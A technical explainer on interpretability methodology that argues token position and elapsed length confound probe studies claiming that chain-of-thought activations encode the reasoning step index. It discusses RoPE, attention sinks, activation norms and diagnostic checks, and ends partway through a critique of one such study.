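# Token position and step index as confounds in activation studies of chain-of-thought

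## Separating the quantities that grow as a reasoning trace is written

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and stating its answer. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a series of long numerical vectors called activations. Interpretability researchers study these vectors to find out what information the model carries along while it reasons. Several groups have asked whether activations record how far the reasoning has progressed, and some have concluded that they do. For example, *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in solutions to maths problems, each numbered step has its own region of activation space.

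By its fifth step, a model has written more tokens than it had by its second. Step number, token count and position in the input all increase together, so an activation that varies with one of them will appear to vary with the others. A confound is a variable, such as token count here, that is correlated with both the label (the step number) and the measurement (the activation) and could produce the association between them by itself.

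### Activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ, leaving out a normalisation step, as

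h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

"Activation" below means the value of h at one token and one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, from the model family that Sun and colleagues studied, has 33 activations per token (one from the embedding and one from each of 32 layers), each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

An attention head at position i draws only on positions up to and including i, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The activation at a token can therefore depend on everything before it but on nothing after it. This also means the experiments need little compute, because an analyst can run a finished trace through the model once and recover the same activations that the model computed while writing it.

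Transformers produce activations for each token but maintain no step-level vector, as *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes explicitly, so the analyst has to build one. Sun and colleagues use the activation at the token just before each step begins. Others use a token from the middle of the step or average over all of its tokens. Some average over everything written so far, which, according to *Streaming Hallucination Detection*, weakens the signal from later steps. This running average is also still confounded with position, because the average index of the first t tokens is about t/2, which grows with the trace.

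A probe is a small model that researchers fit to activations in order to predict a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which trains the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. Most probes are linear, meaning they score each label with a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a bias, Wh + b, and pick the label with the highest score. Researchers restrict probes in this way because a more flexible probe might itself compute the label from weak clues.

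Researchers score a probe on held-out examples. Accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, means little without a baseline. With five equally common steps, random guessing gets 20%, but a probe that only has to separate step 5 from the rest can get 80% by always predicting "not step 5". The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whatever the mix of classes. With more than two classes, researchers can compute AUROC for each class against the rest and average the results, as *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) does for eight kinds of reasoning operation.

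A high probe score shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov objects that researchers fit the probe after the language model has been trained, so nothing connects the probe's success to the model's own predictions. Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) supports this with synthetic tests in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task. Position is an obvious candidate for such incidental information, since a transformer needs word order for almost everything it does.

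### What each variable counts

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Computable at token t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step index | k | number of the current step, under a stated rule for dividing the trace | usually |
| Elapsed length | t | tokens generated since the reasoning began | yes |
| Absolute position | p = P + t | index in the whole input, where P is the length of the prompt | yes |
| Final length | T | tokens in the finished trace | no, only an estimate |
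| Relative progress | t/T | share of the finished trace already written | no, only an estimate |
| Remaining length | r = T − t | tokens still to come | no, only an estimate |

The text so far determines P, t and p exactly, but whether they are easy to decode from a model's activations is an empirical question. There is some evidence that elapsed length is. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on a training method, decoded response length from layer 2 onwards. However, its probe read only the last token of each response, so it compared finished responses of different lengths and did not follow a count through a single response.

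T differs from the other quantities because it lies in the future. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, drew ten fresh completions for each test prompt in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The length of a completion differed from the median of the other draws for the same prompt by 34.8 tokens on average, and no prediction from the prompt alone can be more accurate than that spread allows. Some prompts do nearly fix T, such as a request to count to 50. Without random sampling, as in the work of Sun and colleagues, the prompt in principle fixes the whole trace, but an activation that encoded T would still have to anticipate the result of computation that has not yet happened. A trace that reaches a token limit has no observed T, and Merzouk and colleagues dropped such traces from their data.

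Relative progress, t/T, has the same problem. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) defines it as the length of the text so far divided by the expected total length, which is estimated by sampling continuations. Suppose the model has written 200 tokens. A continuation of 50 tokens puts it at 80% of the way, and one of 300 tokens puts it at 40%, even though the activation at token 200 is the same in both cases. A probe for t/T can therefore at best recover t combined with a forecast of T, and its accuracy may come mostly from t.

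### How the cutting rule sets k

Of the quantities in the table, the step index has the least settled definition. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, lists four families of methods for dividing a trace (by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special tokens or the model's own uncertainty, and by asking a model to do it) and finds no consensus on what a step is. The choice matters here because the relationship between k and t depends on the method used.

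Sun and colleagues make step boundaries unambiguous by instructing the model to open each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, but this also writes the step index k into the text. By the fourth step, the model can attend to three earlier numerals. Solutions in this format have few steps, averaging 4.5 for the instruction-tuned model and 6.9 for one that its developers had trained on longer reasoning. Without the formatting instruction, the instruction-tuned model still used the markers in 64.5% of responses, which averaged 4.6 steps. When it wrote a single block of prose instead, the block averaged 7.7 sentences. The step and sentence counts come from different responses, so they are only loosely comparable.

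Studies usually split longer, unprompted traces into steps at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the literature does this, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the rule by citing PRM800K, a large collection of human-rated solutions whose steps are also separated by line breaks. The rule fails badly on a model that tends to use single line breaks, because k then stays constant while t keeps increasing. It can also split too often in code and algebra, where a blank line may fall in the middle of one thought. *Reasoning Jury* guards against this by cutting only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

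The effect of the choice of unit is clearest when the text stays the same. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an average of 111.7 units per trace when 100 traces are divided by paragraph and 182.3 when the same traces are divided by sentence. The average index at the end of the trace is therefore 63% larger with sentences, even though t and T are unchanged.

Some rules divide a trace by its wording instead of its layout. The parser in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cuts at transition markers such as "Now", chosen separately for each model, and merges fragments shorter than about 100 characters. Merging removes the shortest steps, which should make step lengths more even and tie k more closely to t. On 545 traces, averaging 62.1 steps, the parser matched a language model's reference division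 on 91.5% of steps and cut too little on 8.4%. That is a good result for most purposes, but a step index is more sensitive to these errors because one missed boundary lowers the number of every later step. At the average rate, a trace would contain about five such errors, although they are unevenly spread, since 79.3% of traces had no more than 5% of their steps wrong.

Capping the number of steps changes what the step index measures. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits each trace at blank lines and, if there are more than 100 steps, merges neighbours until 100 remain. A trace with 140 paragraphs ends up with 60 single steps and 40 double ones. This limits computation, but traces of 140 and 1,000 paragraphs now both finish at k = 100, so on long traces the index measures relative progress in hundredths. The index then also depends on how many paragraphs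 are still to come, so the model could not compute it at token t, which is why the table says "usually".

Labelled spans weaken the link between k and t the most. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 mark stretches of text by function, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and kept spans of up to 300 tokens. Human annotators' majority label matched GPT-5's in 76.2% of the spans they checked. Each label is a kind of step rather than a number, but it still correlates with position, because extracting the givens tends to come early and the final answer late. Classifiers given only a span's position reached an average AUROC between 0.71 and 0.75 across three models.

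### A toy trace

Traces of exactly five steps illustrate how closely step index k and token position t are related. Step lengths are independent, with a mean of 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 10. The analyst reads one activation per step, on the token just before the step starts. That token is always at t = 0 for step 1, and on average at t = 40, 80, 120 and 160 for steps 2 to 5.

The starting point of step k is the sum of k − 1 earlier lengths, so its variance is 100(k − 1). Averaged over the five steps that gives 200. The differences between the five mean starting points contribute a variance of 40² × 2 = 3,200, where 2 is the variance of the numbers 1 to 5. The total variance of t is therefore 3,400, and the covariance of k and t is 40 × 2 = 80. Then

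r² = 80² / (2 × 3,400) = 6,400 / 6,800 = 0.94

(r here is the correlation coefficient, not the remaining length), and the correlation is about 0.97.

Real steps vary more in length than those in the toy trace, but this variation weakens the correlation between token position and step index less than one might expect. For n steps whose lengths have a standard deviation c times their mean, the same calculation gives r² = 1 / (1 + 6c²/(n + 1)). The toy trace, with c = 0.25 and n = 5, has a correlation of 0.97. A trace of 100 steps with c = 1, where steps of 5 tokens and steps of 100 would not be unusual, has the same correlation because long and short steps average out. Variation between traces does weaken the correlation, for example when one model or problem type consistently produces longer steps than another.

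Prompt length also matters, but only for absolute position. If prompt lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens and are independent of everything else, the correlation between k and p falls to 0.86, while the correlation between k and t stays at 0.97. Mixing long and short prompts therefore partly separates step number from absolute position, but does not separate it from elapsed length.

### Three causal cases

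Suppose a probe on the toy traces predicts k well. Both t and k grow as a trace is written, since every token adds one to t and every boundary adds one to k. It is still unclear which of them affects the part of the activation that the probe picks up.

```
Position alone   text so far --+--> t ----> activation ----> probe
                               +--> k

Step alone       text so far --+--> t
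                               +--> k ----> activation ----> probe

Both             text so far --+--> t --+
                               +--> k --+--> activation ----> probe
```

The cases make different predictions about traces in which k and t come apart. Consider two activations at t = 100, one from a trace with brisk steps that is about to begin step 4, the other from a slower trace about to begin step 3. If position alone is at work, the relevant part of the two activations should match. If step alone is at work, they should differ as activations from steps 3 and 4 differ anywhere else. If both contribute, the difference should be there but smaller than usual, since part of the ordinary gap between the two steps came from position. (The diagram leaves out wording. An opening step often restates the question and a closing one often announces a result, so vocabulary can mark k as well.)

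Ordinary probe accuracy pools all the activations, and most of them come from places where k and t agree. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals t exactly and nothing in the activation depends on k. If step lengths follow a normal distribution, the best cut-points on that coordinate identify the step correctly 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Step 1 is always identified correctly, and most of the mistakes fall among steps 3, 4 and 5, whose starting points overlap. If the coordinate instead carries k and nothing about t, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.34 of a step, the accuracy is also 88%. Accuracy therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases, and neither can AUROC, because t alone separates step 5 from step 4 with an AUROC of about 0.93.

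Testing on fresh problems does not help, because k and t have the same correlation in the new traces as in the old ones. The control task, the standard safeguard in probing and one that Barez and colleagues recommend, does not help either. In a control task, researchers refit the probe to random labels and check that its accuracy collapses, which catches a probe that merely memorises its training examples. But randomising the step labels breaks their link with position as well as with the steps, so a probe that reads only t would still pass.

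## Finding out how far activations depend on position

A probe can pick up position instead of step number only if the activations contain position. Earlier transformers added a separate vector for each position to the token embeddings, so position was there from the start. Most open models now use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which act only when an attention head compares two tokens and depend only on the distance between them. The activations of these models still contain absolute position, but the amount varies with the model, the layer and the stretch of text, so a researcher has to measure it.

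### How position gets past a relative encoding

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position i (counting the first token as position 0), the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j up to and including i. This gives a score s(i, j). The head then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to one:

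a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 0)) + exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

RoPE rotates every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the attention score s(i, j) depends on position only through i − j. Two tokens five positions apart get the same score at the start of an input as a thousand tokens later, provided their queries and keys were the same before the rotation.

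The attention weights can depend on absolute position even when the scores depend only on distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point to the softmax denominator as the reason. The causal mask stops a token from attending to later ones, so the denominator for a token at position i has i + 1 terms. If all scores are equal, a token at position 9 gives each visible token a weight of 0.1, and a token at position 999 gives each a weight of 0.001. The output of the first layer can therefore vary with absolute position. The next layer computes its queries and keys from that output, so from the second layer on, the scores can also depend on absolute position.

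Position can reach the residual stream only if at least one token differs from the others, so a growing denominator is not enough by itself. If the input is one token repeated, all the value vectors are identical, and any weights that add up to one return the same output. Every position then has the same activation in every layer. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head's weights on such an input are not all uniform, but uneven weights on identical values still average to the same vector. For a probe to use position across many inputs, the token also has to differ in a consistent way.

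The first token usually makes later activations depend on position. It can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral models put a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker there, so the activation at position 0 is constant. When Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, its standard deviation across prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured. Later tokens mix this constant vector with more and more others, so its share of the mix indicates how many tokens came before. Qwen2.5 adds no BOS marker, so the vector changes with the first word of the input unless a chat template opens every prompt with the same marker.

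Researchers knew that the causal mask could supply positional information before they studied this effect in RoPE models. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Haviv and colleagues successfully trained causal transformers with no positional encoding. Without the mask, this would have failed because attention would have treated the other tokens as an unordered set. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a causal transformer can in principle recover absolute position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) objects that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

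Training experiments give the objection some support. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models without positional encodings on sequences with a positional bias at either the beginning or the end. With the causal mask, the models learned only the bias at the beginning. If the mask worked like a full position code, they should have learned the bias at the end as well.

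Ruscio and colleagues found the same emphasis on early tokens in RoPE models. They predicted attention scores from distance alone, with a free parameter for each distance, and measured how much more variance they could explain by adding the two tokens' absolute positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain averaged 0.30 for tokens in the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven, 0.03 for positions 12 to 24 and 0.003 beyond position 200. In a smaller Llama model, the gain was about as large on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so it does not depend on meaning.

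These figures describe attention in 256-token inputs. Position can have a small effect on attention and still be easy to decode from activations. Removing the direction that best predicted position lowered the gain by only 3%, which suggests that the model spreads information about position over many directions.

Ruscio and colleagues also run the models with the mask switched off, to estimate how much of the effect comes from the mask and how much from position information already in the residual stream. Their estimates conflict. Over all heads of Mistral-7B, 12% of the effect survives without the mask, but in every layer the surviving share is about 50% or more. The overall share is a weighted average of the layers' shares, so it cannot be lower than all of them. The evidence that both sources contribute is much stronger than the evidence for any particular split between them.

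### Attention sinks and massive activations

The first token does more than mark the start. In many heads it receives most of the attention whatever its content, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe two further peculiarities of sinks, which they show in Llama 3.1 8B. The sink's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, and its residual-stream activation is much longer. (The length of a vector is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.)

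A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, but attending to a token with a tiny value vector has nearly the same effect. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant in this sense on Wikipedia text and active on GitHub code. The weight on the sink therefore reflects content as well as position, and some heads may switch on and off as a trace moves between prose and code.

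Ruscio and colleagues measured how long the activation at position 0 becomes.

| Where measured | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Layer 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| Layer 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| Layer 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last layer (27 and 31) | 248.0 | 325.8 |

In both models, the middle-layer values are about 14 times the norm of a typical later token at the same layer, so that norm is roughly 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral.

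Most of this length comes from a few coordinates, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes an earlier definition, under which a coordinate is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median. The paper does not use these thresholds because small models show the same pattern at lower values. In its tests, the three largest coordinates were the same for ten unrelated passages, but three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their top three in common. An analyst who wants to exclude these coordinates therefore has to find them again for each model.

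There may also be sinks at positions other than 0. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS marker to position 8, a sink appeared there, and replacing the marker with an uncommon token almost eliminated the sink in a Llama model. They conclude that sinks attach to particular tokens. But the Qwen model they tested has a full-strength sink at position 0 without a BOS marker, and Guo and colleagues report that other tokens can become sinks by coming first. Both a token's identity and its position seem to affect whether it becomes a sink.

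Delimiters can be a problem in reasoning traces because researchers often read activations at line breaks and other step boundaries. Guo and colleagues note that a delimiter token can act as a sink in models such as Llama 2. If some of the tokens being read are sinks, a difference between steps could come from which delimiters the steps contain. A simple precaution is to flag every token whose norm is several times the layer's median and check where those tokens fall.

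### A toy head that keeps time

An invented example shows how a sink can turn into a clock. Take a trace with no prompt, so that t and absolute position are the same number, and let its first token be the sink. One head gives the sink an exponentiated score of 100 and every other token an exponentiated score of 1. At token t the head sees the sink and t − 1 other tokens, so its weight on the sink is

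w(t) = 100 / (100 + t − 1)

| Token t | Weight on the sink | Weight on all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The output is w(t) times the sink's value vector plus 1 − w(t) times the average value vector of the other tokens. As t grows, the output moves steadily from the sink's value vector towards that average, whatever the text is about. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, as in the models that Guo and colleagues examined, the output grows from 8% of the average at token 10 to 91% at token 1,000. A probe trained to tell early steps from late ones could use this change, even though nothing in the head represents steps.

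How precise is the clock? The text does have some influence, because the average value vector varies from trace to trace. Suppose that, measured along the line from the sink's value to the typical text value, individual tokens scatter independently with a standard deviation equal to the whole length of that line. Dividing the scatter of the output by its rate of change gives an error in tokens of

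√(t − 1) × (99 + t) / 100

The error is about 3 tokens at token 10, 20 tokens at token 100 and 350 tokens at token 1,000. By token 10,000 it is as large as t itself. Real text stays on one topic for a while, so neighbouring tokens do not vary independently and the errors would be larger. But a model has hundreds of heads, and a head with a stronger attention sink would track position further into the text. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that linear probes for relative progress did worse on longer traces. Position estimates that become less precise later in the text would have that effect, but so would final lengths that are harder to predict.

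A long prompt makes this head's attention weight on the sink vary less over the trace, because the weight depends on absolute position. With a 500-token prompt, it falls from 0.16 at the tenth token of the trace to 0.06 at the thousandth.

Trained models seem to build up position from their first few tokens in a similar way. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations at each position over about 32,000 text samples. After the first layer only about the first four positions had distinctive averages, but by the seventh layer the averages were spread out evenly over all positions.

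They then removed the position-specific part of chosen tokens from the attention computation of a 1.1-billion-parameter RoPE model. When they removed it from tokens 1 to 4, the averages at later positions had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to the originals. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) When they removed it from tokens 4 to 256, the similarity was 0.99. The first intervention also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6 to over 1,000, so some of the change may reflect general breakdown. But the contrast between removing it from four tokens and removing it from about 250 is hard to explain unless the early tokens have a special role.

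### Whether norms grow along a trace

If activation norms grow over the course of a trace, the norm alone would give a probe a rough token count. People often claim that norms do grow this way, but they tend to confuse growth across positions with growth across layers.

Activation norms are well documented to rise with depth, generally because each layer adds to the residual stream. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that average norms in several Qwen3 models stayed low through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in about the last quarter. This growth doesn't affect comparisons between steps as long as the activations come from the same layer, but it can mislead in other ways. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between a layer's norm and the strength of features that they associate with reasoning. They computed these correlations across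 layers, and any two quantities that both rise with depth will be correlated.

The most useful evidence on growth across positions comes from *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026). Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms in seven models on ten collections of text, treating prompt tokens and generated tokens separately. Prompt-token norms depended strongly on position, but generated-token norms were nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model.

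| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 478.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 149.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 126.1% | 8.8% |

A single token can produce the large numbers for prompts, so they do not show that norms climb steadily through the prompt. If the first token in a 100-token prompt has a norm of 14 and all the others have a norm of exactly 1, the coefficient of variation is 114%. Aparin and Gaintseva likewise attribute much of the effect to the first few positions, after which the variation settles down.

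Norms could still change substantially with position even though their coefficients of variation are small for generated tokens. If norms rose in a straight line over the generated text and nothing else affected them, a coefficient of variation of 12.5% would correspond to a rise of 43% of the mean. Aparin and Gaintseva also plotted the average norm at each position, which is better evidence and is nearly flat. The base Llama model is an exception, with much greater variation in its generated text. The steering experiments generated 128 tokens at a time from ordinary text and instructions, so the result may not extend to a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens.

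Zhang and colleagues come closest to providing contrary evidence from reasoning. They compared Qwen3-8B's responses with written-out reasoning to its direct answers, tracking the norm at layer 34 token by token. The norm was higher with reasoning, and the gap widened at later tokens. Position alone can't explain a gap between two responses at the same token index. But the gap could have widened because norms fell in the direct answers, rather than because they rose during reasoning. Direct answers also tend to be shorter, so the comparison at later tokens may rest on a few unusually long ones.

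For instruction-tuned models, the evidence is against a general rule that norms grow along generated text. Whether they grow along long reasoning traces is still open. Theory does not settle the question, because the toy head's output grows if the sink's value vector is small and shrinks if that vector is large. Even a flat norm would be only weak evidence that activations don't depend on position, since an activation can keep the same length while its direction changes with every token.

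### Diagnostics to run before any step probe

All of these checks use activations that the study has to collect anyway. The study can start by plotting the norm against t, with a separate curve for each layer. Medians and quartiles are safer than means, which one sink can dominate. The plot should include only traces that reach its right-hand edge. Otherwise the later points come only from long traces, which often come from harder problems, and a change in the mix of problems can look like a trend. The next step is to divide the traces by prompt length and redraw the curves. If the curves for short and long prompts line up when plotted against absolute position, the pattern comes from the input as a whole, as with the toy head. If they line up only when plotted against t, something about the trace itself is responsible.

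The norm shows nothing about direction. For that, average the activations at each position, as Dong and colleagues did, and subtract the overall average:

m(t) = mean activation at token t − mean activation over all tokens

The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between m(t) and m(t′) for every pair of positions. The subtraction is essential because activations in one layer usually share a large common component. For example, if two position averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. After subtracting the common part, (10, 0), the similarity is −1.

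Averages over few traces are noisy. If activations at each position scatter around their mean with total variance V, the averages of N traces at two positions have an expected squared distance of about 2V/N even when the true means are the same. With 200 traces that is 1% of V, which may be as large as the effect of interest. Computing the averages separately on two halves of the traces shows how much of the pattern repeats. Averaging over windows of, for example, 20 tokens reduces the noise.

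If activations drift with position, their similarity should decline smoothly with distance. Steps can produce the same pattern, because step boundaries fall at different tokens in different traces, and averaging over traces blurs even a sharp change between steps into a gradual one. Differences in wording between openings and conclusions have a similar effect.

Researchers can find out what the model does without any steps by repeating the calculation on text whose content has no systematic relation to position, such as windows cut at random from ordinary documents. Placing these windows after prompts like those in the study lets them cover the same range of positions. Any drift that remains comes from the model's handling of position. Random tokens control for content even more strictly, but they are unlike anything the model normally processes.

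The next check is how much of the variance in activations a smooth function of t can explain. Fit a flexible curve, such as a spline, to each coordinate using some of the traces, and measure the explained variance on the others. A straight line is not enough. Between tokens 1 and 1,000 the toy head's weight on the sink depends on t and nothing else, yet a straight line explains only 69% of its variance. It is also worth reporting the result both on raw coordinates and after giving every coordinate the same variance, because a few massive coordinates can otherwise determine the total. (The same fitted curves can later serve to subtract position from the activations.)

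Even when position explains little of the variance in activations, a linear probe can sometimes predict it accurately. For example, if an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with random variance 1, and one of them also contains a position signal with variance 99, position accounts for only 2.4% of the total variance. A linear probe can still predict position from that coordinate with an R² of 0.99. Studies therefore also need to run the reverse regression, by training a linear probe to predict t from the activations and reporting its error in tokens on held-out traces. If the typical error is smaller than the length of a typical step, a step probe could do well using position alone.

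The final check is to repeat every analysis without the first tokens, leaving out position 0, then the first 5 positions, and then the first 25, where Ruscio and colleagues found most of the effect on attention. If the pattern disappears, it came from the sink and its neighbours. A study that uses only generated tokens has already left these positions out, since they belong to the prompt, but it should still repeat the analysis without the opening tokens of the trace and without any high-norm delimiters. Dropping the sink's activation does not remove its influence on other tokens, so every later activation in the toy trace still contains w(t).

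*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), a paper on a method for breaking activations down into simpler features, uses another quick test. It inserts a padding token at the beginning of the text to see whether a feature depends on absolute position. One token is a very small shift compared with the length of a reasoning trace, so a study of step number would need a longer insertion. The insertion should also come after the BOS marker, because placing it in front would move the sink.

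### What normalization removes and what it leaves

Many studies divide each activation by its norm or compare activations by cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. Both methods remove differences in scale but not in direction. If an activation at token 1,000 is twice the activation at token 100, the two are identical once normalized, and their cosine distance is zero. But suppose an activation has a content component of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a position component that grows from 1 to 3. This growth turns the activation by about 11 degrees. Dividing by the norm does not change that angle, and a linear probe can detect it.

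| What the analyst uses | Position effect on scale | Position effect on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, or Euclidean distance between them | stays | stays |
| Activations divided by their norm | goes | stays |
| Cosine distance | goes | stays |
| The norm alone | stays | goes |

Gao and colleagues also subtract the average of each activation's own coordinates before scaling it to length 1. This removes any shift that affects all coordinates equally, but it leaves drift in almost every direction in place, so it is not equivalent to subtracting the average activation at a position.

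There is direct evidence that activations change direction with position. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compared identical tokens spaced 2,048 tokens apart. The first queries were the same at all 64 repetitions before RoPE was applied, but the activations' directions then diverged more with each layer. The paper attributes this to RoPE. However, later repetitions also had more tokens before them, including earlier copies of the same text, which attention heads can recognise and use. The reference point was position index 0, where an attention sink usually occurs. The experiment shows that cosine similarity does not cancel the effects of position, but it doesn't isolate distance as the cause.

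Normalization can even introduce position into coordinates that were free of it. Suppose one coordinate carries content and stays at 12, while another carries position and rises from 9 to 16. The norm of the pair rises from 15 to 20, so the normalized content coordinate falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This is a reason to run the diagnostics on the version of the activations that the step probe will use, and not only on the raw ones.

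The model does something similar to its own activations. In the common design that McClendon and colleagues describe, each block normalizes the residual stream before using it, so the block's computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. A probe trained on raw activations can therefore use a change in norm that hardly affects the next layer. If a probe does well when trained on raw activations but not when trained on normalized ones, the information it found was mostly in the scale, and the model may make little use of it.

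Aparin and Gaintseva ran this kind of comparison for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness. They trained probes on raw activations, on activations divided by their norm and on the norm alone. The normalized probes did about as well as the raw ones, while the norm-only probes stayed near chance. These concepts are therefore encoded in the direction of the activations, but the result can't be extended to position, which enters the activations through its own mechanisms. Training the same three probes to predict t would show whether a given model encodes position in the direction, the norm or both.

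## Reading a claim that each step has its own region of activation space

Sun and colleagues found that linear probes could identify which step a model was about to write, in some cases almost without error. They concluded that "the model tracks where it is in the reasoning progress". Whether that follows depends on what else differs between activations taken before Step 1 and those taken before Step 5.

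### What the authors did and found

The study used three variants of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Instruct model, and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on written-out reasoning. Each variant solved GSM8K problems in the numbered "Step 1:" format and put a marker such as #### before the final answer.

The researchers took the activation at the token just before each marker, at every layer. For each step number, they trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to separate the activations before that step from those before all the others. They trained each probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They trained another probe in the same way for the final-answer marker. Using the token before the marker is sensible because the number of the coming step is not yet in the text.

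In all three variants, the Step 1 probe was more than 99% accurate at every layer, and the Step 2 probe reached that level by layer 2. Probes for later steps became accurate at deeper layers. The Step 5 probe's accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 58% in the base model to 77% in R1-Distill, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. The probes for Steps 3, 4 and 5 eventually came close to 100% in the base and Instruct models but stayed lower in R1-Distill.

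The paper's project page illustrates the trend with t-SNE plots, in which the steps overlap at layer 0 and form distinct clusters by layer 31. Because t-SNE places similar activations close together but does not preserve the distances between clusters, the plots add little to the probe results.

The accuracies should be compared with the baseline of always answering "not Step 5". The Instruct model wrote 4.5 steps per solution on average, with a median of 4, so at most half of its solutions had a fifth step. Counting the final-answer marker, each solution supplied about 5.5 activations on average, of which at most 0.5 were for Step 5. If the test data kept that mix, the baseline would be right at least 91% of the time. An accuracy above 90% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the near-perfect scores in deeper layers are well above the baseline. Training gave both classes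 equal weight, which discourages a probe from always answering "no" and explains how one could score only 58%. AUROC would have been easier to interpret.

### Three explanations that need no step tracking

The simplest alternative explanation is elapsed length. In the toy trace of five steps, a predictor that uses only t can separate Step 4 from the other steps with about 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for always answering "no". If GSM8K steps vary in length about as much as the toy steps, the near-perfect scores in the base and Instruct models must come from something more precise than t. The paper does not report step lengths in tokens, so readers can't check this assumption.

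A linear probe's success at picking out a middle step doesn't rule out elapsed length as the explanation. If the probe had only a single coordinate equal to either token position t or step index k, its score would rise or fall steadily along the trace and could not peak at Step 3. Picking out a middle step requires information spread over several directions, and Ruscio and colleagues' results suggest that position is spread in this way.

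The number of the previous step could supply the missing precision. When the model is about to write "Step 4:", the text already contains "Step 3:", and an attention head can copy information about that numeral into the current activation. The model has to do something like this anyway to number the next step correctly. A probe could then identify the step perfectly even if the model did not track how far the reasoning had progressed, and it might do just as well on five numbered sentences about unrelated subjects.

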